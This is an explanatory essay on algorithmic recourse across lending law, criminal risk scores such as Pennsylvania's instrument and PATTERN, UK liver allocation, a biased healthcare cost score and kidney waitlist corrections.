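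The legal duty to investigate disputes remains, but the CFPB has withdrawn much of its guidance on it. Its list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, includes a 2022 circular on reasonable investigations and a 2021 opinion about matching records to people by name alone, a practice that has caused some of the mix-ups between people who share a name.

### The law in December 2026

In the United States, the Act itself requires lenders to give specific reasons, so withdrawing guidance doesn't remove that duty. According to NCLC (2025), a consumer-law organisation, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. Two of them were circulars on refusal notices. The 2022 circular, on complex algorithms, told lenders that they couldn't justify breaking the rules by saying their technology was too opaque to understand, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault. The 2023 circular warned lenders not to pick the nearest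 reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real one.

The commentary still requires lenders to give reasons that accurately describe the factors they used, so a lender with an opaque model has to find out why it refused someone. NCLC explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

A rule that the CFPB issued in April 2026 matters more for comparisons between groups. The agency's page on Regulation B, the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lists three main changes, none of which concerns refusal notices:

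- It removes the "effects test", under which a practice could be illegal because it harmed one group more than another without good reason, even if nobody intended that.
- It narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying.
- It restricts special purpose credit programs, which lenders set up for people who might otherwise not get credit. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible.

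The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The complaint in National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026) argues that the rule contradicts fifty years of settled law. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule, and written arguments are scheduled to continue until 12 January 2027. Lenders must follow the new version unless the court sets it aside.

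If an auditor finds that a lender leaves far more Black than white applicants without recourse, Regulation B therefore no longer treats that disparity as unlawful without evidence of intent. Mortgages are different, because the Supreme Court has read the Fair Housing Act as allowing claims based on effects (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A*, 2026). Business lending has also become harder to measure, because a separate rule from May 2026 dropped reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report on loans to small businesses.

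European law comes closer to requiring a counterfactual explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough.

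That explanation would give applicants more information than a US notice does, since it covers the direction and size of a change. It still wouldn't show whether the applicant could make the change. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The right covers only automated decisions, but in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

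Under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, when a lender uses automated processing to assess a borrower's creditworthiness, the borrower can ask for a person to explain the assessment, hear her view and review the decision. These rights mostly help borrowers contest decisions. The directive doesn't cover mortgages, and national laws implementing it were due to apply from 20 November 2026.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The Act classes credit scoring as high-risk. It originally set August 2026 as the starting date, but a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so a lawyer could argue that it already applies, but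 applicants may not be able to rely on it before December 2027. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it may add little for borrowers.

### What a credit measure has to contain

None of these laws requires a lender to measure whether refused applicants can do what would get them approved. For credit, the most useful result is the share of refused people who could get approved within a stated number of months:

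$$\text{share}(T)=\frac{\text{refused people with a feasible change that leads to approval within } T \text{ months}}{\text{all refused people, with or without a score}}$$

An auditor should report whether recourse is feasible within several periods, such as 6, 12 and 24 months. The time has to include paying off debt with interest and waiting for the credit report to update and for old items to drop off it. If a lender's staff review applications after the model has scored them, an applicant should count as approved only after passing both stages.

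To decide what is feasible, the auditor needs to know each person's savings, monthly surplus and how much their income varies. Most lending models don't include all of this, so the auditor would have to ask applicants or use their bank records with permission. People who could get approved by correcting an error or by accepting a smaller loan belong in separate categories, because neither group has to improve its finances.

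An audit's result depends as much on which applicants it counts as on the time limit it sets. Suppose a lender refuses 100 people in each of two groups, and 10 people in the first group and 40 in the second have no credit score. In both groups, 70% of those with a score could get approved within a year, but only 10% of those without one could. An audit that leaves out people without scores would report 70% for both groups, while one that includes them would report 64% for the first group and 46% for the second.

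## Criminal justice: risk scores built on a past that cannot be changed

A refused borrower can reapply in a few months or try another lender, but a defendant cannot choose another court, and most of what a risk score records about him happened before his arrest.

How much a person can change his risk score depends on when he is scored. At bail and at sentencing, a court scores him once, and nearly every input describes his past. In prison, staff score him repeatedly, so some inputs can change between assessments. *Preliminary provisions*, part of the Pennsylvania Code's rules on risk assessment, makes a similar distinction between tools. Simpler tools use only static factors, such as past convictions, and demographic factors, such as age. Later tools add dynamic factors that can improve, such as employment and substance abuse.

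A better score also guarantees less than it does in lending, because a judge makes the decision. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) cites research on two states where judges responded to the same score differently depending on race, which an audit of the score alone would miss. In Kentucky, judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. In Virginia, they sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

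### A sentencing score that young men cannot lower

The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards* have required the state's courts to use the instrument since July 2020. It covers most crimes other than drink-driving and adds up points for age, sex, the current conviction, past convictions and any juvenile record. The total runs from 0 to 18. Under 5 points is low risk (about 18% of people), 5 to 11 is typical (about 78%) and 12 or more is high (about 4%).

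Lawless and colleagues used their search for confined regions to test whether age and sex alone could keep someone out of the low category. They assumed people could change everything else, including their past convictions and the crime they were being sentenced for, as long as the changes were consistent. For example, nobody could have a past drug conviction and no past convictions. The search still found two groups who could never score low.

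According to Pruss, anyone under 21 gets 5 points for age, which is enough to rule out the low-risk category. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) gives men 1 point for their sex and women none. Lawless and colleagues name men aged 21 to 25 as a confined group, which fits a score of 4 for that age band plus 1 for being male. A woman of 50 or over starts at 0, so she can have up to 4 points for criminal history and still count as low risk.

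Removing sex from the score would have made this worse. Outside reviewers from Carnegie Mellon University recommended removing it in 2019, but the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing calculated the effect and kept sex as an input. Without it, the cutoff for low risk would have dropped by a point, to under 4. The share of women in the low category would have fallen from 30.5% to 17.3%, while men's results would have stayed the same. If people aged 21 to 25 get 4 points for age, women of that age would also have lost any chance of scoring low.

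*How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) finds a consensus against using race as an input but none on sex or age. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court approved the use of sex in COMPAS, a commercial tool, because including it made the tool more accurate. New Jersey law prohibits gender discrimination in recommendations on pretrial release, and regulations in Illinois and Oregon list neither sex nor age as a risk factor.

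It is less clear what a young man in Pennsylvania loses by never scoring low. The judge doesn't see his category. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation-general*, the sentencing form carries the same note, "Additional Information Recommended", for low and high scores, and no note for typical scores. The note is meant to prompt a report that could help the judge identify candidates for alternatives such as treatment programmes. A 22-year-old man with 12 points therefore gets the same note as a woman with 2, and a 22-year-old man with 5 points gets none.

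Few judges seem to act on the note anyway. Pruss interviewed 15 criminal judges, along with probation officers and Commission staff, and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the instrument, which one called "a non-thing". Only 17% of the judges she approached took part, but she thinks they probably knew more about such tools than most. The Commission's first analysis also found no effect on sentencing. Pruss adds that ordering more reports could keep defendants in jail longer while they wait.

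The audit therefore proves that the instrument excludes two groups from a category, but not that either group gets longer sentences. In September 2026 the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing listed the instrument on its website as in effect, and the Pennsylvania Statutes' *Adoption of risk assessment instrument* still requires the Commission to have one.

### Rescoring in federal prison

US federal law comes closer to offering prisoners recourse. The First Step Act of 2018 required a system that periodically reassesses prisoners, based partly on dynamic factors, which can change. It also requires that prisoners at every risk level have a "meaningful opportunity to reduce their classification" while in prison. The resulting system is the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN), which the Federal Bureau of Prisons has used since January 2020.

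A lower risk category can mean leaving prison sooner. Prisoners without a disqualifying offence earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they spend in approved programmes, or 15 days if their category is minimum or low and stays there over two assessments. They can generally use the credits to leave early only if they are in one of those two categories.

PATTERN has separate scales for men and women, and each person gets two scores, one for any reoffending and one for violent reoffending. A prisoner counts as lower risk only if both scores are in the minimum or low category. The *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), by the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, lists the points. On the men's scale for any reoffending, age can add as many as 35 points and criminal history as many as 40. A current conviction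 for a violent offence adds 5. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Male PATTERN Form* uses the same values.

A prisoner can remove far fewer points through their own efforts. A high school diploma removes 2, residential drug treatment 4, eleven or more courses 12, and two or more work programmes 2. The total of 20 is slightly less than the 21 points by which a man's score falls when he moves up three age bands.

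Suppose a man under 26 has the longest criminal history on the scale and a current violent offence, but no points for past violence, escapes or misconduct in prison. His general score is 35 + 40 + 5 = 80. The table shows how his two scores change with age, both if he completes no programmes and if he earns all the reductions.

| Age | General, no programmes | General, all reductions | Violent, no programmes | Violent, all reductions |
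|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 26 | 80 (high) | 60 (high) | 42 (high) | 32 (high) |
| 26–29 | 73 (high) | 53 (medium) | 38 (high) | 28 (medium) |
| 30–40 | 66 (high) | 46 (medium) | 34 (high) | 24 (low) |
| 41–50 | 59 (high) | 39 (low) | 30 (medium) | 20 (low) |
| 51–60 | 52 (medium) | 32 (low) | 26 (medium) | 16 (low) |
| Over 60 | 45 (medium) | 25 (low) | 22 (low) | 12 (low) |

If he does everything that lowers his score, he reaches the low category on both scales at 41. If he completes no programmes, he never reaches it, because his general score is still 45 after he turns 60. A man who starts a ten-year sentence at 25 therefore cannot reach low risk before his release, whatever he does.

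Whether this man has recourse depends entirely on how much time the audit allows. On the men's general scale, a man over 60 with the worst static record scores 58 points if his last serious violence was more than 15 years ago. With every reduction and no recent misconduct, he scores 38, which is low. He also reaches low on the violent scale, and the women's scales work the same way. An audit that let people age without limit would therefore find that nobody in federal prison has a fixed prediction. The sensible limit is the prisoner's release date, less the time he hopes to save, because a low score on his last day comes too late to help him.

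### What a court accepted as a meaningful opportunity

Frank Delorenzo, who was serving 112 months for conspiracy to commit robbery and was expected to be released in June 2028, made much the same calculation about himself. Between April 2022 and April 2023 his general score fell from 68 to 55, the lowest score in the high category. He worked out that even if he took every programme available, he would get no lower than medium before his release and so couldn't use his credits, of which he had earned 290 days by March 2024. Representing himself, he asked a federal court in Virginia to rule that PATTERN broke the statute.

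Judge Robert Ballou dismissed *Delorenzo v. Nunley* in September 2025. He accepted that Delorenzo might not be in prison long enough to reach low risk, but held that the law entitles prisoners to a chance to reduce their classification, not their sentence. Delorenzo was one point from medium risk and could get there with one work programme, non-residential drug treatment or six more courses. Ballou considered that a meaningful opportunity.

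This looks weaker once the violent score is included. Delorenzo's was 40, and the high category on that scale starts at 32. Each of the three options would have lowered his score by only 1 point. According to the National Institute of Justice, a prisoner's overall category is the worse of the two. On that basis, none of the options would have moved him out of high risk.

Delorenzo also objected to the weight PATTERN gives to static factors. The statute calls for reassessment based on factors "including" dynamic ones, and Ballou read that word as allowing static factors too. He noted that every court to consider the question had agreed. The federal appeals court for the region had not yet ruled on the "meaningful opportunity" argument, but an appeal in a similar case, *Swan v. Rokosky*, had been pending there since April 2025.

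In a third argument, a form of contestation, Delorenzo said that his conviction shouldn't count as violent because the Supreme Court had struck down part of the definition of a "crime of violence" in another federal law. Winning this point would have cut his general score to 50, which is medium, without his having to take another course. Ballou held that PATTERN can use its own definition because it has a different purpose, predicting reoffending.

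Delorenzo could lower his score but had no feasible way to be released earlier. The ruling shows that a law can guarantee that a prisoner can lower his score without guaranteeing him recourse. An auditor therefore has to specify the decision that matters to the prisoner, which here is early release.

### How far scores move in practice

The National Institute of Justice studied 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019 and compared their first and last risk scores. Among those with at least two assessments, the average general score fell by 7.5 points for men and 7.7 for women. About 30% of both men and women ended in a lower risk category, 67% stayed in the same one and 3% moved up.

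Age accounted for 32% of the fall in men's general scores and 47% of the fall in their violent scores. For women, the figures were 17% and 7%. Some of the remaining fall also came from the passage of time, because PATTERN takes off points as past violence, escapes and misconduct become less recent. The report doesn't separate those reductions from the ones people earned through effort.

Fewer men reached the low category on both scales than moved down one level. The share at minimum or low risk on both scales rose from 40.4% to 49.9% by the last assessment. That net increase equals 16% of the men who started above low risk on at least one scale.

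One reason may be that many people completed no programmes. In the full group, 44.8% had finished none of the courses that count and 76.8% had finished no work programme. Of the people with an identified drug problem, about five in six had completed no treatment. These figures don't show whether people declined a place, couldn't get one or left too soon to finish. The Bureau scores people on waiting lists for its high school equivalency classes as if they were already taking part. This spares them a 1-point penalty but hides the shortage of places from anyone who looks only at the scores.

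All of these people left prison before PATTERN came into use, and researchers calculated their scores afterwards from prison records. Nobody in the study was taking courses to earn PATTERN points or the new credits, so later groups may have completed more courses. Many prisoners also couldn't have earned the extra credits, since only 57% of the men and 88% of the women had offences that would have made them eligible.

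### Equal progress from unequal starting points

The table shows results for men on the general scale, by race and ethnicity. "Higher risk" means medium or high.

| | First score | Last score | Higher risk at first | Higher risk at last | Completed no course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 36.2 | 29.8 | 45.6% | 38.0% | 44.2% |
| Black | 50.0 | 42.8 | 73.4% | 59.1% | 42.5% |
| Hispanic | 38.9 | 33.7 | 46.6% | 39.2% | 47.7% |
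| Asian | 29.6 | 22.9 | 30.6% | 26.0% | 42.4% |
| Native American | 48.0 | 45.6 | 72.2% | 65.3% | 64.0% |

Black men lowered their scores slightly more than white men did, and slightly more of them had completed a course. But the average Black man left prison with a higher score than the average white man had at his first assessment. Most of the difference comes from inputs that neither can change. A third of the white men had the lowest level of criminal history and 29% were over 50, compared with 12% of the Black men in each case.

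As in lending, the choice of denominator affects the comparison. Of the men who started at higher risk, a net 19% of Black men and 17% of white men had moved out of it by their last assessment. An audit of only those men would show that Black men did slightly better, even though 59% of all Black men were at higher risk at their last assessment, compared with 38% of all white men.

Native American men made the least progress. Their scores fell by an average of 2.4 points, and nearly two-thirds of them had completed no course. The report doesn't explain why, but an auditor looking for missing programmes should start with this group.

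The general scale also overestimates the risk of some groups. Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend within three years than white men with the same score, Hispanic men 4.3 points and Asian men 9.3 points. The pattern among women was similar, although the result for Asian women was not statistically significant. Native Americans of both sexes were more likely to reoffend than their scores predicted. The violent scale underestimates the risk of Black men, who were 4.9 points more likely to be arrested for violence than white men with the same score.

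A Black man whose score overstates his risk has to do more to lower that score than a white man with the same true risk to reach the same risk category.

Prisons can measure how many of the people they rated as risky were in fact safe, which lenders usually can't do for the applicants they refuse. Of the Black men who did not reoffend within three years, 41% had left prison with a medium or high general score, compared with 19% of the white men who did not reoffend. Social burden falls on these men, although a full measure of it would also include the effort each had to make. The National Institute of Justice cautions that such rates tend to differ whenever groups reoffend at different rates, even if the tool is unbiased.

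### How policing and sentencing get into the score

"Reoffending" in these figures mostly means arrest. The general measure counts any new arrest except for minor traffic offences, and any return to federal prison, whether or not a court convicts the person. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, some of those arrests lead to convictions and a longer criminal history, which raises the score. The same policing would also lead to more rearrests after release, making the higher score look correct. The true overprediction for Black men would then be larger than 6.6 points.

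One extra step of criminal history adds 8 points on the men's general scale, and a prisoner would need to complete at least four courses to offset it. Two men who behaved identically, but lived in neighbourhoods that police patrolled differently, could therefore need very different amounts of effort to reach the same risk category.

Using convictions instead of arrests removes some of this bias. Pennsylvania made that switch after critics told its Commission that racial profiling affects arrests. The Bureau of Prisons began work on a similar measure in 2023 with the University of California, Berkeley. But nearly every conviction starts with an arrest, so convictions keep some of the bias. The National Institute of Justice accepts that both criminal history and arrest data may be biased, and says it is often difficult or impossible to tell which differences between groups are genuine.

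Judges' sentencing decisions can also worsen a defendant's record. *Compounding Injustice* (2020) uses Philadelphia cases to examine whether sentencing differences unrelated to a defendant's conduct lead to more prison time later. In the federal system, longer past sentences generally add more criminal history points, so a defendant who once drew a harsh judge may get a longer sentence for another offense years later.

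### Clearing a record

Getting a conviction expunged or sealed is the only action that can change a static factor, and few people manage it when they have to apply. In *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (2020), Prescott and Starr found that only 6.5% of eligible people in Michigan had their records cleared within five years of qualifying. They attribute this to people not knowing about the option and to the fees, paperwork and court visits. Expungement was actionable for everyone who qualified, but the application process made it infeasible for many.

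Some states now clear certain records automatically. Pennsylvania passed the first such law in 2018, and Michigan has since passed one. Automatic clearing helps people who would never have applied. Because it requires no effort from them, an audit that counts only a person's own actions would miss it.

Sealing a criminal record may do little to lower a risk score, though. It usually hides the record from the public, which helps with background checks in hiring, but courts and police can often still see it. Because of waiting periods, sealing also tends to come too late for someone already facing a sentence.

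Pennsylvania's instrument can count history that other parts of the system no longer consider, such as juvenile findings that have lapsed under the state's own sentencing guidelines. Under the Pennsylvania Code, it also treats acceptance into some diversion programmes as a conviction, though people often enter those programmes to avoid one. The 2019 draft counted another such programme, accelerated rehabilitative disposition, which the adopted rule leaves out. Before crediting record clearing as recourse, an auditor has to check whether the tool stops counting a cleared record.

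### Desert and public safety

The case for recourse is weaker in criminal justice than in lending. A sentence is partly a response to what someone did, and on a retributive view, nothing they do afterwards can change what they deserved. Someone who holds this view could consider a system sound even if it gives a murderer no way to shorten his sentence.

That argument supports fixed sentences better than fixed risk scores. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing says its guidelines already reflect retribution, and that information about risk and needs helps judges choose among the options the guidelines allow. Desert doesn't justify never counting a 20-year-old as low risk within that range, since courts often treat youth as a reason for less blame. In New York, people sentenced as juveniles have argued that COMPAS punishes them for their youth. A federal court let their expert inspect the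 data behind the tool, according to *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*

Public safety is a stronger reason to limit recourse. Static factors help predict reoffending, and reoffending rates differ widely between PATTERN's risk categories. Within three years, 77.5% of the men at high risk on the general scale had reoffended, compared with 9.6% of those at minimum risk. If the Bureau gave courses many more points than their ability to predict reoffending justifies, it would release more people who go on to commit crimes.

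Changes in the score also help predict reoffending. Among men whose general category fell while they were in prison, 35.5% reoffended within three years, compared with 47.4% of those who stayed in the same category and 64.8% of those who moved up. This doesn't prove that the courses worked, because the men who finished them may have been less likely to reoffend anyway. But it gives the Bureau a reason other than sympathy for the prisoner to reward progress.

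Safety is also no reason to withhold the courses. If a prisoner stays at medium risk because the courses were full, the Bureau could add places without changing how the scale awards points.

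## Healthcare: when the patient cannot or should not change the inputs

The standard recourse problem assumes that the person affected is the one who acts, and that whatever changes the decision is worth doing. In medicine both assumptions often fail. Most inputs are facts about the patient's body, and the people best placed to change the decision tend to be doctors, insurers or whoever designed the score. Changing an input can also be bad for the patient. A prisoner who finishes a course to lower his risk score has done something the prison wants to encourage, but a patient waiting for a liver can usually raise her priority only by getting sicker.

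### How the UK ranks patients for a liver

In March 2018 the UK began offering livers from brain-dead donors mainly to named patients anywhere in the country, instead of to the transplant centre in whose zone the donor died. For each liver, a program calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for every eligible patient:

$$\text{score} = \text{expected survival with this liver} - \text{expected survival without a transplant}$$

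Both terms count only survival over the next five years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor as inputs, so a patient's score differs from one liver to the next. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. There is no pass mark, because an offer depends on who else is waiting.

Some of the patient's inputs can't change, such as age, type of disease and past abdominal surgery. Others, including bilirubin, sodium and fluid in the abdomen, can change from week to week. But the score rises when a patient's expected survival without a transplant falls, so the changes that raise it are mostly signs of a failing liver. An auditor who checked only whether inputs can change would wrongly conclude that patients have plenty of recourse.

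Whether the patient is in hospital is an unusual input, because doctors can change it without changing how ill she is. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that the scheme set its weight to zero in May 2023 for patients without liver cancer.

### Younger patients and the five-year limit

Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 30 with one, and a 65-year-old would live 1 year without one and 12 with one. The younger patient gains 27 years and the older one gains 11. If survival counts only up to five years, the younger patient gains 2 years and the older one gains 4, so the older patient gets the liver.

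The scheme's developers chose the five-year limit because their data covered that period. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out that about 85% of recipients survive five years, so expected survival with a transplant is roughly 4.5 years for most groups. Because this estimate barely differs between patients, the score mostly measures how soon each would die without a transplant. A patient group objected to the limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began.

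The most detailed evidence on age comes from a modelling study by Attia and colleagues in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* (2024). PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by seven patient groups, quotes the study. Attia and colleagues took blood results and ages from 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish transplant unit since 2002, combined them with synthetic data, and calculated what the score would predict. UKELD is an older UK measure of liver disease severity, and patients normally need a UKELD of at least 49 to join the waiting list.

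| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older and younger groups were equally ill by UKELD and two other measures used abroad, but the older group's median score was almost twice as high. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer with a UKELD below 49, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60.

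The age gap in waiting times also widened. Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer on average than those over 60. By 2023 the difference was 156 days, according to NHS figures that the BBC obtained and Social Care Today reported.

The ranking may still be right. If older patients with the same blood results die sooner, giving them priority saves lives. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, a study by the scheme's own developers (Allen, Taylor and colleagues), found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years and that survival after a transplant didn't worsen. The scheme also switched from regional to national offering at the same time, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the score. Later results, which include the pandemic, are more mixed. Between 6% and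 12% of patients, depending on the year, died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme.

A longer time horizon wouldn't necessarily put the youngest patients first either. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares people who had a transplant with people who didn't. The gain in survival was 4.9 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.4 at 30 to 49, 6.3 at 50 to 69 and 3.7 from 70 onwards. But the study also stops counting survival after a certain point, so it probably underestimates the gain for people in their twenties.

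### Routes to a liver outside the score

The UK score did not exclude all young patients, although Lawless and colleagues cite it as a real case of fixed predictions and write that it precluded all of them from a transplant, however ill. NHS Blood and Transplant told Narayanan and colleagues that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers in three financial years because the score ranked them as the patient who would benefit most. Another 285 in that age group had received livers by other routes. The prediction was therefore not fixed for everyone under 40, but a young patient's chances can't be calculated without the number who were waiting.

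An audit of the score alone would miss most of the ways in which patients get livers. Patients with acute liver failure can join a super-urgent list. When a donor dies after the heart stops, the liver goes to a transplant centre, which chooses the recipient itself. One in ten livers from the national scheme goes to a separate list, ranked by waiting time, for patients whose symptoms the score captures badly. Excluding offers from the first wave of the pandemic, about 2,400 of some 6,600 transplants from deceased donors in the scheme's first 90 months went to patients selected using the score.

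A patient can't choose any of these routes herself, though. Narayanan and colleagues describe Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, who found out about the score by accident. Her doctors knew little about it and couldn't override it, and she had no way to appeal. A UK appeals panel can add a patient who doesn't meet the usual criteria to the waiting list, but this doesn't raise her score. In the United States, a hospital that thinks a patient's score understates how urgently she needs a liver can ask a national board for a higher one, according to *Ongoing Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* from OPTN, the national transplant network.

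Patients have gained more when the scheme's managers changed the score. The first version predicted that someone with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. As a result, patients with cancer rarely got a liver through the score in its first three years, and they could do nothing about it. The managers revised the estimates in October 2022, but in April 2025 the patient groups were still asking whether the revision had worked.

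A wider revision is coming. A review committee's draft report recommended that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted input, and that it immediately introduce an appeals process for priority and build a calculator so that people can see their scores. These details come from *NLOS*, a September 2025 statement by PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC). Doctors often diagnose this liver disease in people in their twenties or thirties. The charity also complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had never taken effect. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and named Ian Rowe, one of Attia's co-authors, as a leader of the implementation. The policy in force from October 2025 still lists age as an input.

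Popoola and Sheppard attribute the lack of recourse in healthcare to biology. A patient cannot change her age, but how much it counts against her depends partly on the five-year limit, which people chose and could change.

### When a score rewards past spending

Liver patients with high scores are at least likely to be very ill. US hospitals and insurers also use scores to select patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and easier access to appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such score at a large teaching hospital, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

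The score used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider referring their patients above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that the Black patients' illnesses were more severe. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

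A counterfactual explanation for a patient just below the cut-off would be that she would have been above it if her care had cost more last year. She could raise her costs by going to the emergency department more often, which might do nothing for her health, or by becoming more ill. A Black patient would also have to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. A measure of how difficult recourse is would count that extra illness as effort, even though she cannot choose to develop another chronic condition.

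The study estimates the effects of a fairer score in several ways. In one simulation, the researchers swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained new models on the same records. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The second comparison better indicates what a hospital would achieve by changing what its model predicts, since a real model can't rank patients by illnesses they haven't yet had.

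The company that made the score then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, but this gap was 84% smaller when the score predicted health as well as cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues' results show why the usual audit would miss the problem, although they didn't study recourse or show patients any explanations. The audit could find that nearly everyone below the cut-off had an actionable change, because claims can always go up. Even with the improved score, a patient can do nothing sensible to qualify, because she would still have to get sicker. A better test is whether people who need the programme get into it, through the score or a doctor's referral.

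### Getting approved without getting better

Suppose a hospital sends surgical patients home once a model puts their risk of infection below 10%, and the model uses only temperature. Of 1,000 patients, 900 have a normal temperature, and 45 of them (5%) have an infection. The other 100 have a fever, and 60 of them have an infection. A patient with a fever can lower her temperature by taking paracetamol. Her estimated risk then falls to 5% and the hospital sends her home, but any infection is still there.

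König and colleagues call this the difference between acceptance and improvement. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022), they show that recourse aimed at acceptance can lead people to game the model without improving the outcome that it predicts. For an action $a$, the two requirements are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{acceptance:}\quad & P\big(f(x^{a})=+1\big)\ge t\\
\text{improvement:}\quad & P\big(Y^{a}=1 \mid x\big)\ge t
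\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x^a$ is the patient's data after the action, $Y^a=1$ means she is actually free of infection after it, and $t$ is the probability of success that the recommendation must reach. Paracetamol meets the first requirement but doesn't help meet the second.

A causal model alone doesn't solve the problem, because a method that uses one to search for actions could still recommend paracetamol, which does lower temperature. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025), a later paper by König and others, compares such methods with improvement-focused recourse, which looks for an action, such as taking antibiotics, that makes the good outcome likely. If the predictive model is accurate, such an action will usually reverse the decision too.

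It is hard to know what an action will do for a particular patient. One version of the method requires the full equations connecting the inputs and the outcome, which doctors almost never have. The other requires only a diagram of what causes what, and uses average effects instead of individual ones. Average effects are closer to what clinical trials provide, but a treatment that works on average can still fail for the patient who receives the advice.

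Advice aimed at acceptance can also stop working once many people follow it. If all 100 patients with a fever take paracetamol, all 1,000 now have a normal temperature, and 105 of them have an infection. When the hospital retrains its model on these records, a normal temperature implies a risk of 10.5%, so everyone is kept in hospital, including the 855 who never had a fever or an infection. If the 100 take antibiotics instead, and 50 of the 60 infections clear up, the risk at a normal temperature is about 5.5% and everyone can go home. König and colleagues prove more generally that recommendations may become invalid if they change or depend on inputs that don't cause the outcome. They therefore advise recommending actions only on causes.

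Auditors need to check what a paper means by improvement. In one formulation in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), people choose the least burdensome action that raises their predicted score by a set amount. But a patient's predicted score can improve while her health stays the same, so a method that meets this condition may not meet König and colleagues' condition.

### Correcting kidney waiting times

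Many patients moved up the kidney transplant waiting list without doing anything. Doctors use a blood test to estimate a patient's filtration rate, which measures how well the kidneys work. For years, the common equations multiplied the result by about 1.16 or 1.21 for Black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier. In the United States, adults start accumulating waiting time when the estimated rate falls to 20 or when they start dialysis, and longer waiting time gives them higher priority for a kidney.

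With a multiplier of 1.16, a Black patient reached 20 only when her rate without the race term had fallen to about 17.2. If that rate was falling by 2 points a year, she started to accrue waiting time about 1.4 years later than a white patient with the same blood results. With a multiplier of 1.21, the delay was about 1.7 years. An auditor working with her action set would have marked race as immutable and found that she could qualify only by letting her kidney function decline.

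The US transplant network banned equations with a race term from its waiting-list rules in July 2022. From January 2023 it also required every kidney programme to look for Black patients on its list who would have qualified earlier, and to apply for the missing time on their behalf. Programmes had a year to do this. The Associated Press reported that by mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 Black patients had gained an average of two years, and more than 2,800 of them had received a transplant. Some of those 2,800 would have had a transplant anyway, so the correction didn't cause all of these transplants.

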